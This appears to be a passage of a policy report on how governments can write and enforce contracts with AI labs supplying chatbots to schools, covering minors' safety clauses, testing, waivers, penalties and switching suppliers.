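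Public pressure probably helped, since Microsoft signed about a week after New York City banned pupils in its elementary and middle schools from using AI tools for a year and Los Angeles announced broad restrictions. Anthropic has since adopted the standard. But Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that by December only about two dozen districts had shown interest in adding it to their Microsoft contracts. The United States has around 13,000 districts. A national ministry could avoid this problem by putting the terms into every school's contract at once.

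Keierleber also describes a dispute in which Google told school districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Any ministry should anticipate this, and its contract should guarantee that schools keep the supplier's other services if they switch off the AI. A right to opt out is of little use if the school loses something it uses every day.

### The ordinary app on a pupil's phone

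The union's standard covers only products designed mainly for education. That is reasonable for a school contract, but the standard doesn't apply when pupils use general-purpose products such as ordinary ChatGPT after school. Before AI Leap began, surveys found that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students used commercial chatbots for schoolwork.

The gap is widest for younger children. When Estonia extended its programme to basic schools in September 2026, it trained their teachers but did not give pupils the app, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, acknowledged to the newspaper that these pupils use AI on a massive scale. Waiting may be wise while nobody knows whether the app helps, but meanwhile these pupils have only the commercial products.

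Teachers can help a little. A 2026 survey of 5,000 European teenagers by the think tank ThinkYoung found that 36% of those with no guidance from a teacher let AI do their assignments, compared with 18% of those with some. Guidance may not explain the whole difference, but it costs much less than new software. It won't, however, stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice outside school hours.

To protect minors who use chatbots outside school, the state needs either a law or a deal condition that covers that use. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to take extra precautions with users they know to be minors. A law like this also covers companies that don't want to sell to schools. A ministry without such a law can ask the lab to accept tests of its ordinary app as part of the school deal. It can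 cite OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), in which the company accepts that the responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people and that companies should build in safeguards by default.

### A clause on minors

This clause would suit a national contract for schools. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Product.** Pupils use only the school version described in the annex. The Company opens no account for a pupil under 15. The safest settings are the default, and only the school can relax them.
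2. **Limits.** The school version does not produce sexual content, play a romantic partner or claim to have feelings for a pupil. It remembers nothing between sessions unless the school turns memory on.
3. **Crisis test.** Before launch, a tester chosen by the Ministry runs 200 scripted conversations about suicide, self-harm and abuse in each teaching language. At least half run to more than 50 messages. The app must direct the pupil to the correct local service, and give no harmful advice, in at least 196.
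4. **Content test.** The tester makes 500 attempts to get round the limits in paragraph 2. No more than five may succeed, and none may produce sexual content about a child.
5. **Repeats.** The tester repeats both tests every six months and before the Company changes the model that pupils use. The Ministry publishes the scores but not the scripts.
6. **Data.** The Company does not use pupils' prompts, files or answers to train models, even after removing names. A senior officer confirms this in writing every year.
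7. **Ordinary app.** The limits on sexual content and romantic role-play also apply to users in the country whom the Company knows or predicts to be under 18. Every six months an independent tester measures, with volunteers of known age, how many minors the system takes for adults and how many adults it takes for minors. The Company publishes both rates. The first may not exceed 10% at launch or 5% a year later.
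8. **Research.** The Ministry chooses the researchers. The Company gives them the data they need, with names removed, and may comment on their findings but not delay or prevent publication.
9. **Suspension.** If the school version fails a test, the Ministry may suspend pupils' access the same day and pay nothing for those accounts. Access returns when the app passes the same test with new scripts. Teachers' accounts and the Company's other services continue, and pupils can still download their work.

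An app passes the crisis test if it fails no more than four of 200 conversations. If failures are independent, an app that fails 5% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing, while one that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance. If the test used 20 conversations and allowed no failures, the app with the 5% failure rate would pass more than a third of the time. A ministry that wants to save money should therefore run the test less often before it reduces the number of conversations.

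OpenAI has already accepted a separate version and a training ban in Estonia, so labs should find those paragraphs easy to accept. They will probably resist the terms on the ordinary app most, because it reaches people the ministry isn't paying for and because a high error rate could be used against them in a lawsuit. If a lab refuses the limits on that rate, the ministry should still insist that the lab publish it. Parents could then see how many children the system misses, and legislators would have a figure to start from.

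The minimum age will cause more disagreement within the country than with the lab. Some parents will want their 12-year-olds to have the tool that children abroad are using, while others will want no AI in school at all. Estonia let teachers and pupils decide how much to use the app, and Greece lets whole schools decline. A ministry can allow both and still require every participating school to use the tested version.

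## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

The draft clauses set dates for tests, reports and payments. Once the deal is signed, someone in the ministry has to notice when one of those dates passes and respond. World Bank staff paid borrowers that had plainly missed conditions, so a ministry should decide before it signs how it will check the lab's work and what it will do about a breach.

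### Seven steps after signature

| Step | What the ministry does | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | Gives one official, with a deputy, the power to stop a payment | A report is late and nobody has written to the lab |
| Record the starting position | Tests the product and counts its users before the contract begins | At the first review, the two sides argue about the starting figures |
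| Fix measures and dates | Gives each condition a test, a deadline and a source of evidence | A date passes with no result and no written waiver |
| Appoint an independent checker | Chooses and pays someone who does not work for the lab | The checker's report relies only on the lab's documents |
| Release benefits in stages | Ties each payment or group of new users to a completed check | The lab has every benefit while a condition is still outstanding |
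| Publish results | Reports on the same measures at least once a year | A measure that the lab failed last year is missing this year |
| Review before renewal | Decides whether to stay while it still has time to leave | The ministry renews because switching would take too long |

The official who negotiated the deal is a poor choice to oversee compliance, because every breach she reported would reflect badly on her own work. The ministry should measure an app's failure rate on the first day, which is easy to forget during a launch, and save the test scripts, the scores and the exact name of the model. If it first measures the failure rate six months later, it can't tell whether the lab has made the app better or worse.

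British law offers a usable model for measuring and reporting a supplier's performance. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, a public body that has set performance measures for a contract must assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the result. The government's *Guidance: Contract Performance Notices* (2025) sets out that most contracts above £5 million need at least three measures. Officials rate performance on each measure as "good", "approaching target", "requires improvement" or "inadequate", with "other" for cases that fit none. A parent or journalist can understand these ratings without reading the contract.

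The British rules also leave room for evasion. The yearly notice covers only the three measures that officials consider most important at the time, so a department could stop reporting on one that its supplier keeps failing. A reader could spot the change by comparing notices, because the guidance asks officials to mark new or changed measures and the government's website links each notice to the previous one. A ministry that writes its own rules can avoid the problem by reporting on every safety measure every year.

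American practice shows why the checker should be independent. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells federal agencies how to buy language models that meet the Trump administration's standards for truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies collect documents from the vendor, such as its usage policy and its own test results. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo also requires agencies to give their staff a way to report bad outputs. A ministry could easily copy this requirement, and it would be useful because teachers and caseworkers will see faults that scheduled tests don't cover.

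An outside checker may be too expensive for a small contract. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) offers a cheaper alternative for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews its risk assessment, and the official who accepts the risks must see the reviewer's comments. This reviewer is less independent than an outsider but still more likely to find a problem than the team that wants to launch the system.

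Under the memo on unbiased AI, agencies should add its requirements to an existing contract, where practicable, before they use any option to extend it. For a service that staff use every day, the review should start about nine months before the contract ends, because leaving a supplier can easily take more than six months.

### Who may excuse a missed condition

A lab will sometimes miss a date for a good reason, and a ministry with no waiver procedure will excuse it informally. The Executive Office of the President has written rules for a related case, in which a US agency wants to skip a safeguard on its own high-impact AI. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant the waiver, and the officer may not delegate the decision. The officer must explain in writing why following the rule would increase the overall risk or block critical work. The officer must also report the waiver to the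 budget office within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified, and can revoke it at any time.

Each agency must also publish a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, or state that it has none. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden administration's version had a similar waiver process and that the explicit duty to disclose was new. One weakness is that the chief AI officer, who decides on waivers, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and so has a reason to grant them.

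In a deal with a lab, the minister or one senior official outside the contract team should decide whether to waive a condition. A waiver could last up to 90 days, with one extension of the same length. After that, the ministry should either enforce the condition or amend it openly and reduce the benefit. The ministry should publish the reason for the waiver before it releases the benefit. It should never waive the checker's access, because it would then have no way to judge whether the lab is meeting the other conditions.

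A published waiver can be very short. This one is invented:

> The Company missed the 1 March deadline for its safety results because a fire on 20 February destroyed its testing contractor's equipment. The independent checker has confirmed this. The Minister extends the deadline to 30 April. The Ministry will make the March payment, but no new school will join the programme until the results arrive.

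The last sentence keeps some pressure on the lab. It also protects pupils in schools that have not joined, since nobody yet knows whether the product is still safe.

### A ladder of responses

Without a waiver, the ministry needs a response that fits the breach. A contract can list six, in order of severity:

1. **Written explanation.** The owner asks the lab for the cause and a new date, and the lab has ten working days to answer.
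2. **Public notice.** If the answer is late or unconvincing, the ministry publishes the missed condition alongside the lab's reply.
3. **Withheld payment.** The ministry keeps back the instalment tied to the condition.
4. **Paused expansion.** Current users continue, but the ministry adds no new offices, schools or uses.
5. **Suspension.** The ministry switches off the affected service until it passes a fresh test.
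6. **Exit.** The ministry ends the contract and moves to another supplier.

The ministry should normally respond to a late report with the first step on the list. But if an app is giving pupils instructions for self-harm, the ministry should suspend it the same day and ask for an explanation later. The contract has to say that the ministry can skip steps when people are in danger, or the lab may argue that it was entitled to a letter first.

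A public notice of poor performance can shut a supplier out of other government contracts. In Britain, if a supplier performs badly and fails to improve after a "proper opportunity", the department publishes a notice on the government's procurement website within 30 days. For the next five years, other public bodies may exclude the supplier from their contracts if the problem continues or is likely to recur. A lab that sells to many ministries might fear that more than losing one payment. But officials decide when the supplier has had its opportunity, so a reluctant department can delay the notice for a long time.

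The US government has put the later steps into its AI contracts. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires new contracts for language models to give a vendor a "reasonable period to cure" a breach of the administration's neutrality standards. If the vendor doesn't fix the breach and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays for removing its product. Many people will dislike the standards, and political neutrality is hard to measure, but the same terms would work for a condition on testing or incident reports. A ministry should replace "reasonable" with a number, such as five days for a broken safeguard and 30 for a late document.

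The guidance on that order also tells agencies to state in the contract that the requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". Without this wording, a lab could argue that a missing safety report is a minor fault because the software works and the customer is using it.

### Why a small penalty can work better than a large one

An invented example shows why the middle of the ladder matters. Suppose a lab has a $30 million contract with a government, and meeting the safety conditions costs it $2 million a year. The government's only penalty is to cancel the contract. Its checker would detect a breach with probability 0.9, but ministers depend on the product and would cancel with probability only 0.05. The lab's expected loss from a breach is:

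0.9 × 0.05 × $30 million = $1.35 million

That is less than the $2 million it saves, so breaking the conditions pays.

Now suppose the government holds back $3 million each half-year until the checker confirms compliance, and would keep the money after a breach with probability 0.8. The expected loss is:

0.9 × 0.8 × $3 million = $2.16 million

Compliance costs the lab $1 million per half-year, so the lab is now better off complying, even though the penalty is a tenth as large.

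The result depends on the numbers:

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Chance the state acts | Expected loss | Saved by breaching | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel $30 million | 0.9 | 0.05 | $1.35 million | $2 million | Breach |
| Cancel $30 million | 0.9 | 0.10 | $2.70 million | $2 million | Compliance |
| Keep $3 million | 0.9 | 0.80 | $2.16 million | $1 million | Compliance |
| Keep $3 million | 0.9 | 0.30 | $0.81 million | $1 million | Breach |
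| Keep $3 million | 0.4 | 0.80 | $0.96 million | $1 million | Breach, narrowly |
| Keep $1 million | 0.9 | 0.80 | $0.72 million | $1 million | Breach |

The threat of cancellation would deter the lab if the lab put the chance of it above about 7%. It may well do so if the government has cancelled a large contract before. The threat of withholding $3 million would deter the lab only if it put the chance above 37%, but a ministry can reach that much more easily by making withholding the default. If the finance office can't pay without the checker's certificate, the money is withheld when officials do nothing. The contract could also send any forfeited money to a trial of a rival product, so that officials don't lose part of their budget by enforcing the condition.

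The example overstates the threat of cancellation, because a lab that loses a $30 million contract also avoids the cost of fulfilling it. If that cost would have been $18 million, the lab loses $12 million of profit, and the expected loss falls to $540,000. By contrast, a lab that forfeits $3 million has already done the work, so it loses the full amount.

The state can delay payment or keep part of it, depending on the breach. A delay is enough for a late audit report, because the lab must still produce the report to get paid. But a warning about a dangerous fault is of little use after somebody has been hurt, so a lab that warns too late should forfeit part of the payment.

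The calculation leaves out damage to the lab's reputation, which could cost it far more than $3 million if other governments read about the breach. It also leaves out accidental breaches. If a lab that tries to comply still has a 10% chance of failing by mistake, it expects to lose $216,000 per half-year in penalties, on top of the $1 million it spends on compliance. The total of about $1.2 million is still less than the $2.16 million it would expect to lose by not trying, but the lab may raise its price to cover the risk. Allowing a short period to fix mistakes makes the contract fairer and probably cheaper.

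Nobody will know the real probabilities, but an official can still use the formula to find the weakest point in her contract. If breaches are unlikely to be detected, she should spend more on the checker. If ministers would never impose the penalty, she should choose one they would be willing to impose.

### What leaving a supplier takes

In February 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits meant to keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The case is the best recent evidence of how long it takes a government to remove a model. It provides little evidence about enforcing safety conditions, because the department wanted fewer safeguards.

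Installing a different model was quick, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff then had to disconnect Claude from other software piece by piece, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones.

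OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. The department still missed its target of removing Anthropic's products by the end of August. On 11 September it expected to move its classified work off them by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department had stopped using them, according to a BBC report of 5 October summarised in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The switch took more than seven months, even though Google, xAI and OpenAI were available as suppliers.

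A school ministry has no classified networks, but it also has fewer engineers. It can prepare for leaving its main supplier by giving a second one perhaps a tenth of the work from the start, which would cost €500,000 a year on a budget of €5 million. The ministry would then already have a contract in place, security checks completed and some staff who know the second product. Without these, leaving could mean months with no service.

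The ministry also needs its records in a format that other products can read. For a chatbot, these records include saved conversations and files, the instructions that staff have written for it, and the ministry's own test scripts. Teachers who would lose two years of lesson plans will resist a switch, whatever the lab has done. Once a year, the ministry should export a sample and open it in the second product, because a contractual right to export is worth little if the files are unusable.

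Ending a deal can also lead to a court case. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but could not escalate a contract dispute by telling other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barring military contractors from unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate case about a different rule. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the department can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work. Other countries have their own laws on this, but a ministry takes less legal risk if it ends one contract, for a breach specified in that contract, and does not interfere with the lab's other customers.

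### Free chatbots for a small state's schools

Many small states will have no payment to withhold, because the lab offers its product to schools free. Dutch schools faced this problem with Google Workspace for Education, a set of online tools with free and paid versions. Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) reports that the consultancy had found ten high privacy risks in a study for two universities, and that a first round of talks with Google removed only two.

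SURF and SIVON, the cooperatives that help Dutch universities and schools buy technology, then asked the national privacy regulator for advice. On 31 May 2021 the regulator advised schools to stop using the product before the new school year unless Google solved the problems. By August, Google had agreed to deal with the remaining eight risks in both the free and paid versions. Among other things, it cut the purposes for which it could use data about pupils' activity from 17 to three.

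Leaving would have been very hard, since 52% of Dutch primary schools used the product and would have had only the summer to replace it. The threat probably worked because it came from a regulator with legal powers, had a fixed date and covered the whole country. Google was also negotiating with the Dutch central government at the time, so the regulator's advice may not have been the only reason for the outcome.

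After the threat, Google accepted an action plan that ran to June 2023, and the cooperatives hired Privacy Company to check the results. Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education* reports that Google had made all the agreed improvements by then. Two risks remained, both about access by Google staff in countries with weaker data protection, and the cooperatives settled these in a separate project. Privacy Company was reviewing fixes for problems it had identified itself, but it worked for the schools, and they published its reports. Schools still needed a paid version to store their content in the EU.

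In a second, invented example, a lab offers free chatbot accounts for two years to all 60 schools in a state with 30,000 pupils. Because the accounts are free, the ministry has no payment to withhold. But the lab wants users, a national success story and perhaps texts in the local language, and the ministry can provide all of these in stages.

| When | What the lab receives | What it must do first |
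|---|---|---|
| First September | 200 teachers in ten schools | Accept the data terms and let the ministry record the starting test scores |
| First January | 2,000 pupils in those schools | Pass the crisis and content tests in the local language |
| Second September | Pupils in the other 50 schools | Deliver its first two reports on time and fix the faults that the checker found |
| Second January | The minister's public endorsement and a collection of old newspapers | Pass the tests again and publish the results |

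The endorsement comes late because the minister cannot easily withdraw it. She can still announce the pilot at the start, as long as she calls it a pilot and the lab is not allowed to use the ministry's name in advertising.

Suppose the second report, due on 30 June, does not arrive. The owner asks for an explanation, and two weeks later she has only a promise to look into it. The ministry publishes a notice and sends it to head teachers and parents. The other 50 schools do not join in September, so the lab loses most of the pupils it was expecting, while the ten pilot schools carry on as before. If the app then fails its next crisis test, the ministry closes the pupils' accounts and leaves the teachers' accounts open.

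The ministry can also call on other parts of the state. The privacy regulator can investigate how the lab handles pupils' data. In an extreme case, the government could block the product, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. The Philippines also blocked it for a time, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026). When Indonesia restored access, its communications ministry promised to verify X's fixes and keep testing them, as VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports.

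Paying the lab a small fee may also be worthwhile. At €10 per pupil a year, the ministry would spend €300,000 and could withhold €150,000 each half-year. That is too little to worry a large lab, but the contract would have a price, and the lab's finance department would chase an unpaid invoice. Alternatively, the ministry could ask the lab for a deposit and keep it if the lab breaks the terms, though a company giving its product away will probably refuse.

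The lab will have the most bargaining power when the free period ends, because 30,000 pupils will be used to its app and the first bill will be on its way. The ministry should therefore ask what the app will cost after the free period before the first school joins. It should hold its renewal review in the autumn of the second year, so that it has time to try a rival product in a few schools before the summer.
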